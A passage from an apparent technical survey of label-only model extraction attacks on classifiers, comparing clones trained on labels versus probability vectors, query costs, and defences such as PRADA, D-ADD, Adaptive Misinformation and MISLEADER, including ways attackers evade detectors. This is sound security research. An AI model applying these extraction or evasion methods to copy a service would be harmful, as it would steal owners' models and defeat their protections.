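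Even so, 474 labels were enough to train a fairly good news classifier. With five classes, they carry at most about 1,100 bits, so most of the clone's information about news must come from BERT. The queries were also unusually suitable because they came from AG News, another collection of news articles with several of the same topics, such as business and sport. An attacker with these articles could sort 474 of them by hand in a day or so, so Shafran and colleagues' argument that the victim is only a cheap labeller applies fully here. It applies much less to Krishna and colleagues' nonsense queries, which no human could meaningfully label for sentiment.

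### Queries written by language models

Random words and Wikipedia text are still standard query sources. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) lists them alongside text chosen for its relevance to the task and questions that test knowledge of a field. An attacker can now also ask a large language model to write a thousand film reviews or customer complaints to send to the victim, just as an attacker copying an image classifier can generate pictures with Stable Diffusion.

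*Label Forensics* (2025) comes close to this design. An investigator wants to find out what each label means in a text classifier that returns only labels. An open language model such as Llama or Qwen writes varied sentences to send to the classifier. The investigator also draws on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and on a collection of harmful sentences, because a language model alone has difficulty covering such material. Another model converts sentences into embeddings and back, so the investigator can move through the embedding space and still send valid text. The method explains the labels and does not train a clone, but an attacker could use the same sentences and labels to train one.

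*Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025), a review, offers indirect evidence of how useful such text would be for training. It describes experiments in which researchers trained BERT on examples that a language model had written for each class. The resulting classifiers were 8.8% more accurate on average over ten tasks when the language model was first given a few real examples than when it worked from instructions alone. Real data still gave the best results. A few real inputs could therefore help an attacker too. In these experiments, each text was labeled with the class that the language model had been asked to write for. An attacker would instead label it with the victim's answer, which would correct the labels of some texts that missed their intended class.

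A language model can also label ordinary sentiment or news topics itself, so an attacker has little reason to copy a classifier for those tasks. The victim's labels are more useful when they reflect decisions that outsiders cannot look up, such as how a platform distinguishes rude posts from abusive ones.

A copy may also be less stable than its agreement on test sentences suggests. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* cloned a BERT classifier that sorts financial news into two kinds of sentiment, and the clones agreed closely with the victim. The researchers then made many slightly different versions of each clone by switching off random parts of the network, and measured *ambiguity*, the share of inputs on which at least one version gives a different answer. With the Knockoff Nets attack, ambiguity rose to 86.8% at the higher settings, while agreement with the victim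 changed much less. Two clones with the same agreement score could therefore give different answers to many individual customers.

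## Labels compared with full probability vectors

Most label-only attacks were never also run with the victim's scores, so their results don't show how much the scores would have helped. A few teams have run the same attack with full probability vectors and with top-1 labels. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and found that every paper making this comparison got better clones from probabilities. DaST is a partial exception, because labels gave the more accurate clone of the Azure tutorial model.

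### The same attack run both ways

*A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of ACTIVETHIEF, compared labels with probabilities on four image classifiers. For each output type, it reported the result from its best rule for selecting photographs. Shi and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison on seven data sets, using pictures from Stable Diffusion. The next table shows these results and those of other attacks that were run with both labels and probabilities, with the gap in percentage points.

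| Source | Victim | Classes | Source of queries | Query budget | Metric | Full vector | Label only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | MNLI sentence pairs | 3 | Wikipedia text | 392,702 | Accuracy | 77.8% | 77.1% | 0.7 |
| Pal and colleagues | MNIST digits | 10 | ImageNet photographs | 10,000 | Agreement | 98.61% | 95.80% | 2.8 |
| | Fashion-MNIST clothing | 10 | ImageNet photographs | 10,000 | Agreement | 82.13% | 73.51% | 8.6 |
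| | CIFAR-10 | 10 | ImageNet photographs | 10,000 | Agreement | 77.29% | 64.20% | 13.1 |
| | Traffic signs | 43 | ImageNet photographs | 10,000 | Agreement | 86.90% | 72.71% | 14.2 |
| Orekondy and colleagues | Kinds of object | 256 | ImageNet photographs | 60,000 | Accuracy | 75.4% | about 57–63% | 12–18 |
| Sanyal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 | Generator, 40 unrelated classes | 20 million / 8 million | Accuracy | 93.96% | 92.06% | 1.9 |
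| | CIFAR-10 | 10 | Generator, 10 unrelated classes | 20 million / 8 million | Accuracy | 90.88% | 85.53% | 5.4 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 10 | Generator, drawn shapes | 20 million / 8 million | Accuracy | 91.24% | 84.51% | 6.7 |
| Beetham and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 100 | Generator, no pictures | 20 million | Accuracy | 45.32% | 9.77% | 35.6 |
| Zhuang and colleagues, running DFME | CIFAR-10 | 10 | Generator, no pictures | 20 million | Accuracy | 76.4% | 23.7% | 52.7 |
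| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 | Stable Diffusion | 5,000 | Accuracy | 88.8% | 81.51% | 7.3 |
| | Imagenette | 10 | Stable Diffusion | 1,000 | Accuracy | 83.9% | 69.97% | 13.9 |
| | ImageFruit | 10 | Stable Diffusion | 130 | Accuracy | 70.8% | 62.36% | 8.4 |
| | ImageYellow | 10 | Stable Diffusion | 50 | Accuracy | 82.4% | 64.14% | 18.3 |
| | ImageSquawk | 10 | Stable Diffusion | 30 | Accuracy | 83.6% | 73.64% | 10.0 |
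| | CIFAR-100 | 100 | Stable Diffusion | 150,000 | Accuracy | 72.3% | 60.51% | 11.8 |
| | TinyImageNet | 200 | Stable Diffusion | 200,000 | Accuracy | 58.5% | 45.97% | 12.5 |

Orekondy and colleagues reported only a ratio, so the label-only range in their row is an estimate. In the DFME row, Zhuang and colleagues rounded the pictures to 256 colour levels in both runs.

The DFME gap is much larger than the others because the attack's gradient estimates fail without scores. The gap therefore shows how much DFME depends on scores, and is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with labels alone.

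### What the DFMS gap contains

Sanyal and colleagues call the version of their attack that uses probabilities DFMS-SL, for "soft label", and the label-only version DFMS-HL. With drawn shapes as the starting pictures, DFMS-SL produced a clone of a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 91.24% accurate, compared with 84.51% for DFMS-HL, a difference of 6.73 points. With photographs from 40 unrelated classes, the figures were 93.96% and 92.06%, a difference of 1.90 points.

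DFMS-SL also had 20 million queries and DFMS-HL had 8 million, so the differences reflect both the scores and the 12 million extra queries. The extra queries may have mattered little. Sanyal and colleagues found that label-only accuracy levelled off within 8 million queries, although they tested this on a smaller victim network. They don't report how accurate DFMS-SL was after 8 million queries. If more queries never make a clone worse, the gap at an equal budget of either 8 or 20 million would be at most 6.73 points.

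The two versions also train the clone with different losses. DFMS-HL uses cross-entropy against the label, while DFMS-SL compares the two models' logits, as DFME does. When Sanyal and colleagues trained DFMS-SL with the more usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, its accuracy fell to 88.40%. That narrows its lead over DFMS-HL to 3.89 points, so the other 2.84 points came from comparing logits. Label-only attackers can't use this loss, and many attackers who see probabilities don't use it.

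The gap between the clones looks more uniform when each is compared with the victim, which was 95.59% accurate. With drawn shapes, the clone trained on probabilities fell 4.35 points short and the label-only clone 11.08 points short. With the 40 classes, the shortfalls were 1.63 and 3.53 points, and with the ten classes they were 4.71 and 10.06. Hiding the scores and cutting the budget together multiplied the shortfall by 2.1 to 2.5 in all three cases. Better starting pictures narrowed the gap between the clones mainly by bringing both closer to the victim.

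### When the scores matter most

**Distance from real data.** The three DFMS results isolate this factor best because they share the same victim and budgets. The gap was smallest with the most varied photographs and largest with drawn shapes. One likely reason is that the victim spreads its probability over several classes when a picture resembles none of them, and the label leaves out most of that information. A photograph of a ship probably gets a high score for "ship" and low scores for everything else, so the label leaves out less. In Wang's experiment on CIFAR-10's real training pictures, adding the victim's probabilities to the true labels improved accuracy by only half a point.

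Other results show this cannot be the only factor. Krishna and colleagues queried with Wikipedia text from outside the victim's task, yet the gap was under one point. Shi and colleagues used generated pictures of the right classes and still found gaps of 7 to 18 points. Their budgets were much smaller. The language experiment used about 131,000 queries per class, while the five ten-class image experiments used between 3 and 500.

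With very few queries, the accuracy gap between clones trained on probabilities and clones trained on labels can disappear because neither learns much. When Shi and colleagues ran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries, its clones reached 13.4% accuracy with probabilities and 12.57% with labels, both close to chance. With enough queries, the gap should shrink again, because labels for many inputs show where the victim's decision boundary lies.

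How soon labels catch up depends on the task. Orekondy and colleagues found that clones trained only on labels stayed at 76% to 84% of the accuracy of clones trained on full probability vectors, at every budget up to 60,000 queries. With 256 classes, 60,000 queries is only about 234 per class, which may be too few for labels to catch up.

Results at the smallest budgets are also hard to interpret. On ImageYellow, a clone trained on 50 probability vectors was 18.3 points more accurate than one trained on 50 labels. Shi and colleagues had already trained both clones on generated pictures, but they don't report the accuracy on ImageYellow at that stage. The vectors may have improved the clone a great deal, or training on 50 hard labels may have made it worse.

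**Number of classes.** A probability vector gives the clone a target for every class on every query, which Pal and colleagues suggest is why it works better than a label. If so, labels should fall further behind as the number of classes grows. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that the gap between labels and probability vectors rose from 7.3 points on CIFAR-10 to 11.8 on CIFAR-100 and 12.5 on TinyImageNet, even though the larger tasks had two to three times as many queries per class.

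The number of classes explains the gap less well for the four victims that Pal and colleagues copied. Digits and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, but their gaps were 2.8 and 13.1 points. The gap for traffic signs, which have 43 classes, was only about one point larger than CIFAR-10's. The difficulty of the task seems to matter at least as much as the number of classes.

Labels can be adequate even when there are many classes. DFMS-HL reached 72.83% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when it started from CIFAR-10 photographs. DeGAN, a related method that also had access to the victim's scores and gradients, reached 75.62% with the same photographs, a difference of 2.8 points. The difference was 35.6 points in the CIFAR-100 experiment by Beetham and colleagues, but their generator started without pictures and made too few examples of some classes.

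An overconfident victim gives one class nearly all the probability on every input, so its probability vectors are close to one-hot labels. Suppose it returns (0.9999, 0.00009, 0.00001) for wolf, husky and cat. An attacker who trains with the Kullback–Leibler divergence gets nearly the same gradient from this vector as from the label "wolf".

An attacker who compares logits can learn more. The logarithms of the husky and cat probabilities differ by 2.2, so the vector still shows that the picture is more like a husky than a cat. This difference disappears if the service rounds its answers to three decimal places, which turns the vector into (1, 0, 0). Overconfidence should therefore narrow the gap between labels and full probability vectors, but how much depends on the attacker's loss and the number of decimal places the service returns.

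None of the paired experiments varied the victim's confidence. Digit classifiers are usually confident, so the small gap on digits is consistent with the explanation, but digit classifiers are also easy to copy. Orekondy and colleagues found that their eye-disease classifier was confident about every image, which gave their adaptive strategy little feedback. That classifier would be a good test case, but they report the label-only ratio for the 256-object classifier instead.

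### How many more labels an attacker needs

Pal and colleagues also tested larger label-only budgets, so their results show roughly how many labels can replace 10,000 probability vectors:

| Victim | Agreement with 10,000 vectors | Best agreement with labels alone | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 82.13% | 81.45% at 15,000; 83.24% at 20,000 | 15,000–20,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.29% | 73.47% at 20,000; 77.41% at 25,000 | about 25,000 |
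| Traffic signs | 86.90% | 86.71% at 30,000 | slightly over 30,000 |
| MNIST digits | 98.61% | 98.18% at 30,000 | over 30,000 |

Without the scores, these attacks therefore needed about 1.5 to 3 times as many queries, and possibly more for digits. The estimates are rough because agreement did not always rise with the number of queries. On clothing, the best label-only result fell from 83.24% at 20,000 queries to 80.83% at 25,000. The estimates also depend on the attacker knowing which selection rule will work best. With random selection, the clothing clone reached only 71.57% after 30,000 labels.

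An attacker who sees only labels can sometimes recover part of the lost agreement without more queries. Pal and colleagues raised the number of selection rounds from 10 to 20 while keeping the budget at 10,000 labels. Agreement with the clothing classifier rose from 73.51% to 78.84%, which closed more than half the gap with full probability vectors. Agreement rose by less than one point for each of the other three victims, and the extra rounds took more computing time.

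The multiple was much larger for the CIFAR-10 classifier that Shi and colleagues copied. Their clone reached 88.8% accuracy with 5,000 probability vectors, but only 87.8% with 200,000 labels, 40 times as many queries. Label-only accuracy rose by only 3.6 points between 10,000 and 200,000 queries. When accuracy rises this slowly, a one-point difference can correspond to a very large difference in queries.

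For simple models, Tramèr and colleagues also found large multiples, about 50 for logistic regression and 100 for softmax regression.

### Why results from different papers don't line up

Experiments in different papers often differ in ways that matter more than whether the attacker sees labels or probabilities, so comparing a label-only result from one paper with a probability result from another does not isolate the effect of the missing scores.

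The choice of victim is one of them. Starting from drawn shapes and using only labels, DFMS-HL produced CIFAR-10 clones with accuracies from 65.70% to 85.92%. This 20-point range is three times the gap between DFMS-SL and DFMS-HL. The victims and clones had different network designs, and the victims' own accuracies ranged from about 80% to 96%.

Pal and colleagues measured the effect of network design more directly by varying the size of both networks and training every clone on labels for 100,000 photographs. Agreement ranged from 73.35% to 87.15% on clothing and from 80.95% to 95.02% on traffic signs. These ranges are about as wide as the largest gap they found between clones trained on labels and clones trained on probabilities.

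Papers also use different measures. Of the 44 in the review by Oliynyk and colleagues, 26 report only accuracy, 6 report only agreement and 12 report both. Ten papers list both labels and probabilities as victim outputs, but none of them reports both measures. If the victim is 93% accurate, a copy with 77% agreement could be better or worse than one with 77% accuracy.

Researchers also stop training at different points. Sanyal and colleagues ran their attack until the budget ended or accuracy levelled off, and reported the accuracy at that point. Rosenthal and colleagues reported DisGUIDE's final accuracy instead of its best, which was slightly higher. The gap would be larger in an unstable run like the one Nguyen and colleagues describe. An attacker without test pictures could not pick the point where accuracy was highest.

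Pal and colleagues set aside a fifth of the query budget for validation, checking the clone on labelled pictures that it did not train on. With a budget of 10,000 queries, they trained the clone on 8,000 pictures and used the other 2,000 to choose its best version. Researchers who instead check the clone on the victim's test set don't count those checks as queries, so their attack may look more efficient than it would be in practice.

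Query budgets also leave out proxy data and pre-training. DFMS-HL's best results relied on a GAN trained, without queries, on thousands of public photographs. Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 clone was already 80.6% accurate before its first query, so it isn't comparable with one that starts from random weights, even though papers describe both kinds of attack as data-free.

A single comparison table can mix query budgets. Pei and colleagues compared how often each attack's adversarial examples fooled the victim, but they gave DFHL-RS 500,000 queries, DaST and DFME 250,000 each, and IDEAL and DFTA 20,000 each. With the fast gradient sign method on clothing images, DFTA succeeded 83.40% of the time and DFHL-RS 73.65%, although DFHL-RS had 25 times as many queries. On digit images, DFHL-RS led by 40.09% to 34.67%. The clothing result favours DFTA, but the digit result doesn't show which attack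 would do better with equal budgets.

Some papers also report inconsistent results. Shi and colleagues give label-only accuracies between 81.51% and 81.8% for CIFAR-10 in several places, but also claim 87% for the same 5,000 queries. An accuracy of 87% would reduce the gap between labels and full probability vectors from 7.3 points to 1.8. The 87% is probably a mistake, because they report only 84.22% after 10,000 queries. For Imagenette, they give both 69.97% and 79.19% with 1,000 queries, so the gap could be 13.9 points or as little as 4.7.

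### What the queries cost

Orekondy and colleagues reported in 2018 that image-recognition services cost $1 to $2 per thousand queries. The charges Yu and colleagues reported for CloudLeak in 2020 work out to $0.50 to $3 per thousand, so $1 is a reasonable figure for that period, though current prices may differ. The next table uses this $1 figure to estimate the cost of three label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. It also gives the number of queries per training image, which Oliynyk and colleagues prefer to queries per model parameter.

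| Attack | Queries | Queries per training picture | Cost at $1 per thousand | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEDG | 30,000 | 0.6 | $30 | 43.86% |
| DFMS-HL, drawn shapes | 8 million | 160 | $8,000 | 84.51% |
| ZSDB3KD | 4,000 million | 80,000 | $4 million | 50.18% |

The two initial clones in DFMS-HL add another $100. Every bill would be a tenth as large at Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, and twice as large at the upper end of the 2018 range.

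A larger bill doesn't guarantee a better clone. ZSDB3KD would cost 500 times as much as DFMS-HL and produce a much less accurate copy.

Researchers also differ on what counts as a small query budget. Thesia and Suthar assume that an attacker will typically stay below 100,000 queries (a cost of $100) to save money and avoid detection. Nguyen and colleagues also aim to keep copying profitable and inconspicuous, but their DisGUIDE run continued past 8.8 million queries ($8,800).

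Hiding the scores adds very little to the cost of attacks that use public photographs. The 10,000 probability vectors in the experiments by Pal and colleagues would cost $10, and enough labels to reach the same agreement would cost about $15 to $30 for three of the four victims. Orekondy and colleagues spent $30 on queries to copy a commercial service that returned confidences for facial characteristics, and their clones reached 76% to 82% of its performance. If that service had returned only labels and the attack had needed three times as many queries, they would have cost $90.

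## Defences that act while queries arrive

Hiding the scores is not enough to prevent copying. Many published defences add noise to the probability vector as each query comes in. Some never change the top label, so they have no effect on customers or attackers who use only the label. If the service turns (0.62, 0.35, 0.03) into (0.45, 0.15, 0.40), the first class, "wolf", is still the top label. An attacker who receives the noisy vector can keep only that label. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, found that noise of this kind was only marginally better than no defence against such an attacker. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) also notes that it does not stop label-only stealing.

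Stronger noise can change the label. Prediction Poisoning, a defence by Orekondy and colleagues, mixes the victim's output f(x) with a second distribution η that is meant to mislead the clone's training:

y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · η

Suppose η puts all its probability on "cat". With α = 0.3, the wolf photograph's vector becomes (0.43, 0.25, 0.32) and the label is still "wolf". With α = 0.4, the vector becomes (0.37, 0.21, 0.42) and the label changes to "cat". But the defence applies to every customer, so honest customers get wrong labels too. When Kariyappa and Qureshi increased the noise, the victim's accuracy for honest customers fell to 0% while the clone's stayed close to 50% on digits and flowers.

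Noise that honest customers could tolerate barely changes the labels. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested three noise defences on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The defences lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. A DFME clone, which learns from probabilities, lost three to nine points, but a DFMS-HL clone, which learns only from labels, lost less than one.

### Watching each customer's queries

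A detector that examines the queries works equally well whether the service returns labels or scores. PRADA, an early example, keeps a history for each client. For each new picture, it measures the distance to the nearest stored picture that the victim model gave the same label. Once it has more than 100 distances, it applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a number close to 1 if the distances follow a bell curve. If the number falls below a threshold set by the owner, PRADA reports an attack.

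Jacobian-based augmentation is easy to catch this way. Each new digit differs from an earlier one by a fixed step of 0.1 in each of 784 pixels, so the two are exactly 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 apart unless clipping interferes. The distances for hundreds of queries therefore cluster at a few values. In *PRADA*, the detector caught this attack after 120 queries on digits and 430 on traffic signs, about when the attacker ran out of natural pictures and began sending altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues' line-search attack made more than 5,000 queries before the detector caught it, because it starts with 5,000 random inputs.

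At suitable thresholds, the defence gave no false alarms on simulated honest traffic. However, an attack that took larger steps in random directions escaped detection on traffic signs until the researchers raised the threshold. The higher threshold caused many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached. The history also takes up about 30 megabytes of memory for a client who has sent 6,000 traffic-sign pictures, or 30 terabytes for a million such clients.

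PRADA is much less useful against attackers who send ordinary photographs. *D-ADD* tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with CIFAR-100 pictures as the attacker's queries. At a threshold that accepted 95% of honest queries, PRADA also accepted 95.5% of the attacker's. It did better when the attacker sent indoor scenes to a flower classifier, accepting 17.7% of them.

The detector proposed in *D-ADD* compares a client's recent queries with the victim's training data. For each class, the owner stores the mean and spread of the training pictures' features in one of the victim's hidden layers. The detector then computes the same statistics for the client's last 16 or 32 queries, grouped by the label the victim gave them. With a single feature, the discrepancy for a class would be

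(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. If the training pictures have a mean of 0 and a deviation of 1, a client with 0.2 and 1.1 scores 0.05, and one with 1.5 and 2 scores 3.25. The detector weights each class by its share of the queries and adds the results. If the total is too high, the service returns a random label.

The table shows how this worked against DFMS with labels alone. MeCo is a defence that changes the victim's training instead.

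| Victim | Victim's accuracy, without / with D-ADD | Clone, no defence | Clone, MeCo | Clone, D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.25% / 98.97% | 97.95% | 98.39% | 12.72% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 90.51% / 90.51% | 73.78% | 74.51% | 10.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.27% / 94.27% | 89.01% | 80.51% | 10.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.53% / 74.16% | 68.71% | 65.85% | 2.85% |
| 17 kinds of flower | 88.75% / 88.75% | 67.05% | 60.48% | 5.61% |

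The clones under D-ADD did little better than guessing. A random label from a ten-class victim is wrong 90% of the time and gives the attacker no information, so repeating queries can't help. The bound on queries for noisy labels does not apply, since it holds only when fewer than half the answers are wrong.

The honest customers in this table sent pictures from the same collection as the training data, which is the easiest case for the detector. *D-ADD* also tested it with honest customers whose photographs of the same objects came from another collection. A threshold that let through 95% of these customers' queries let through only 3% to 6% of the attacker's. The separation is still good, but one honest query in twenty would get a random label.

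PRADA and D-ADD judge each account separately, and *D-ADD* acknowledges that such detectors are weaker when the queries come from many accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* applies a similar idea to language-model services but can test the combined traffic of a group of accounts or the whole service. The detector looks for a shift in the distribution of queries, so the owner doesn't need examples of malicious queries.

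### Looking for movement

Thesia and Suthar proposed a detector called the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble for attacks that search step by step, as their own DiMEx attack does. It first compares the victim's label with those of several small models, each trained on part of the data, and flags the query if too few agree. It then takes the victim's hidden-layer features h_t for each recent query, computes the steps between them,

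v_t = h_t − h_(t−1)

and averages the cosine of the angle between consecutive steps. A high average means that the queries keep moving in the same direction.

Thesia and Suthar expect an average near 0 for honest customers, who send unrelated pictures. But with many features the average should be closer to −0.5, because if one picture has an unusually high value for some feature, the step towards it goes up and the next step tends to come back down. DiMEx's queries may produce a similar average, because the attack sends batches of random variations around each point it tries.

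In the reported results, the detector still reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 84.9% to 21.6%, while with PRADA it fell only to 61.2%. The movement check alone reduced it to 41.2%. Honest users lost 1.4 points of accuracy, and each answer took about two milliseconds longer.

The paper does not define the success rate. The 84.9% reported without the defence matches the paper's agreement figure for a different attack, BESA, at 100,000 queries, while the figure for DiMEx is 83.1%. DiMEx also relies on the victim's scores, so the result is weak evidence about a label-only attacker.

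### Wrong labels for unfamiliar inputs

Adaptive Misinformation, Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, evaluates each query without keeping a history of earlier ones. It treats an input as unfamiliar if the victim's highest probability, m, is below a threshold τ. To make unfamiliar inputs easier to recognise, the owner first trains the victim to assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes for each picture in an unrelated collection.

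The owner also trains a second model to be wrong. If p is the probability that this model gives to the true class, its loss is −log(1 − p), which is lowest when p is zero. The service then returns a mixture of the two models' outputs, with the following weight on the second:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(1000(m − τ)))

This formula works almost like a switch. With τ = 0.7, the weight on the second model is about 0.00005 at m = 0.71 and 0.99995 at m = 0.69. The wolf photograph, with m = 0.62, would get its label from the second model, which might answer "cat". The method can therefore change the label itself, but *D-ADD* lists it as unsuitable for label-only services.

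Kariyappa and Qureshi tested attackers who used only the top label. These attackers got worse clones with Knockoff Nets than attackers who used the whole output vector. With Jacobian-based augmentation, using only the top label sometimes worked better, and the defence was then about as good as Prediction Poisoning or slightly better.

The owner's choice of τ determines how much accuracy honest users lose. Kariyappa and Qureshi report that the defence reduces clone accuracy by up to 40% while honest users lose less than 0.5%. Its largest advantage over Prediction Poisoning comes with a much larger loss for honest users. On the flower classifier, the clone's accuracy was 14.3% with their defence and 63.6% with Prediction Poisoning. In both cases the victim's accuracy fell from 98.2% to about 91%, so honest users lost about seven points.

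The loss is also concentrated among customers whose pictures are ambiguous or unusual. A hospital that sends a difficult scan would get a deliberately wrong answer, even though the victim's best guess might have been right. Attackers who look for inputs near the decision boundary would also get wrong answers, because the victim is least confident there.

In 2021, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi proposed another way to make labels on unfamiliar inputs unreliable. The owner trains an ensemble of diverse models together so that they agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. For example, three models might all label a photograph of a wolf correctly but label a teapot "wolf", "husky" and "cat". If different models handle different queries, the labels for teapots and similar pictures follow no single decision boundary that a clone could learn.

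In *D-ADD*'s comparison, the ensemble lowered the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets clone of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 87.11% to 68.50%, and Adaptive Misinformation lowered it to 77.2%. That attacker received probabilities, so the figures do not measure how well either defence works against an attacker who sees only labels. Sanyal and colleagues object that both defences reduce the victim's usefulness, or fail against an attacker who adapts the queries.

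An owner could also change labels at random for everyone, without trying to recognise attackers. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested this defence against label-only attacks on classifiers for items in a network. Even when the victim flipped 10% of its answers, the paper's own attack still did best of those tested. Flipping that many answers would also reduce accuracy for honest customers, for example from 94% to about 85%.

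### Training the victim to resist copying

Another approach builds the defence into the victim model before it answers any queries. MeCo, from 2023, is designed to counter attackers who generate their own query images. It uses distributionally robust defensive training, which prepares a model for the worst case among a range of possible input distributions. It also randomises the inputs to disrupt the clone's learning.

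Cheng and colleagues replace the victim with a new model d, which learns to match the original on real pictures but to be hard to copy. During training, the owner simulates an attack:

1. The owner crops, flips, distorts and recolours the training pictures to imitate an attacker's queries.
2. A practice clone trains for a few steps on the new model's answers to these pictures.
3. The owner updates the new model to reduce the difference between d and the original on real pictures, minus λ times the difference between d and the practice clone on the altered ones.

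A larger λ puts more weight on resisting the clone and less on matching the original. The owner trains three such models with different network designs and averages their probabilities, because clones tend to be less accurate when their design differs from the victim's.

The table compares this defence with MeCo and two others, ACT and DNF, on victims that started as ResNet-34 networks. The DFMS-HL attacks used 8 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 10 million on CIFAR-100, and the DFME attack used 20 million.

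| Defence | Victim, CIFAR-10 | Clone from probabilities (DFME), CIFAR-10 | Clone from labels (DFMS-HL), CIFAR-10 | Victim, CIFAR-100 | Clone from labels (DFMS-HL), CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.91% | 87.36% | 84.67% | 76.71% | 72.57% |
| MeCo | 94.17% | 51.68% | 76.86% | 75.36% | 59.30% |
| ACT | 94.31% | 46.57% | 73.93% | 75.78% | 55.38% |
| DNF | 94.34% | 53.91% | 76.51% | 78.73% | 52.98% |
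| MISLEADER | 95.46% | 40.70% | 71.04% | 78.15% | 55.82% |

On CIFAR-10, MISLEADER lowered accuracy by 47 points for the clone trained on probabilities, but by only 14 for the clone trained on labels alone. The two clones come from different attacks, so the output type may not explain the whole difference. It could explain part of it, because Cheng and colleagues measure the practice clone's success by how well it matches the full probability vector. Training can therefore make the new model harder to copy by changing scores that a label-only attacker never uses.

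MISLEADER makes the victim slightly more accurate for honest users, probably because it averages three models, but the owner has to run all three for every query. MISLEADER leads ACT by about three points on CIFAR-10 labels, but both results varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

MeCo's benefit against label-only attackers is also uncertain. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the clone's accuracy by 13 points in this comparison but by only three in *D-ADD*'s. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by about eight points in both. In *D-ADD*'s comparison, it failed to protect the digit and clothing classifiers at all.

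### Making queries more expensive

An owner can also leave every answer correct but make it harder to collect many of them. The simplest way is to limit queries. With a cap of 10,000 a day on a single account, the 8.1 million queries of DFMS-HL would take more than two years, but QEDG's 30,000 would take only three days, and 5,000 generated photographs would not reach the cap. An honest customer with a million pictures to sort would also wait more than three months.

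*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes a defence that makes a customer's computer solve a puzzle before the customer can read an answer. The puzzle takes computing time to solve but is quick for the service to check. The service makes the puzzle harder the more information it estimates the account has extracted so far. The victim model's accuracy does not change.

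The estimate comes from PATE, a method designed to protect the privacy of training data. PATE trains several "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and estimates the privacy loss from each query. The more the teachers' predictions differ, the higher the loss. An attacker who sends unusual pictures near the decision boundary should therefore accumulate a high privacy loss and face harder puzzles.

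If the service made a suspicious customer solve a ten-second puzzle for each query, DFMS-HL would need about 2.6 years of computing on one processor, though an attacker with a thousand processors could finish in a day. The 5,000 queries in Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack would take 14 hours on one processor. Puzzles, like query limits, work best against attacks that need many queries.

Detectors can also make an attack more expensive. An attacker can try to hide from PRADA by adding dummy queries that bring the distances back to a bell curve. *PRADA* estimates that hiding 1,600 Jacobian-based queries on digits would take another 14,274. At $1 per thousand queries, this raises the bill from $1.60 to about $16. Across all the attacks, the estimated number of extra queries was three to ten times the original number.

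### Attackers who know the defence

Those estimates are lower bounds, because the researchers chose suitable distances without creating images that had them. When they tried to create such images, for example by adding random noise to natural ones, they did not evade PRADA. The test roughly estimates what evasion would require but doesn't measure how good a clone an adaptive attacker would get.

*D-ADD* trained clones in its adaptive test using Knockoff Nets, which learned from probabilities in the paper's other experiments. The attacker mixed 5,000 real CIFAR-10 pictures evenly among unrelated ones to make each window of queries look more natural. The clone's accuracy was 89.44% without the defence and 27.46% with it. A clone trained on the 5,000 real pictures alone reached 70.48%, so with the defence on, adding the unrelated pictures lowered accuracy. *D-ADD* counts this as successful resistance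 because the attacker gained nothing from those pictures. But an attacker with 5,000 real pictures could send only those, and the detector would be unlikely to flag them.

Kariyappa and Qureshi discuss adaptive attackers but don't test any. They say an attacker could keep only the confident answers, which are more likely to come from the real model. They suggest adjusting the confidence of one of the two models so that confidence no longer shows which model answered. A service that returns only labels already hides confidence from the attacker. Cheng and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work, and Thesia and Suthar report no test of one. So none of these five papers trains a clone from labels alone for an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

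Most of the defences also work only if the attacker's queries look unusual. PRADA flags unnatural distances between queries, D-ADD flags features unlike those of the training data, and Adaptive Misinformation flags low confidence. A diverse ensemble gives inconsistent answers only when a picture looks unfamiliar. *D-ADD* justifies the assumption by arguing that an attacker with plenty of similar data would not need to steal a model. Cheng and colleagues consider it increasingly unreliable, because many victim models are now trained on public data and attackers can have similar data.

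Images from pre-trained generators further weaken the assumption that an attacker's queries look unusual. Adaptive Misinformation would probably pass most Stable Diffusion images of frogs and trucks to the real model. The teachers in PATE would probably agree on how to label them, so the puzzles would stay easy. Of these defences, MISLEADER relies least on the assumption, because its simulated attacks use altered training images, but Cheng and colleagues did not test it against a diffusion-based attack.

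The defences would still limit what such an attacker can learn, because easily recognised pictures reveal little about the victim. An attacker who wants to learn more must send harder pictures, which these defences are more likely to catch. Detection should also work better for tissue samples and other specialised images that Stable Diffusion draws badly, if honest customers' images resemble the training data.

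## Watermarks and proof of ownership

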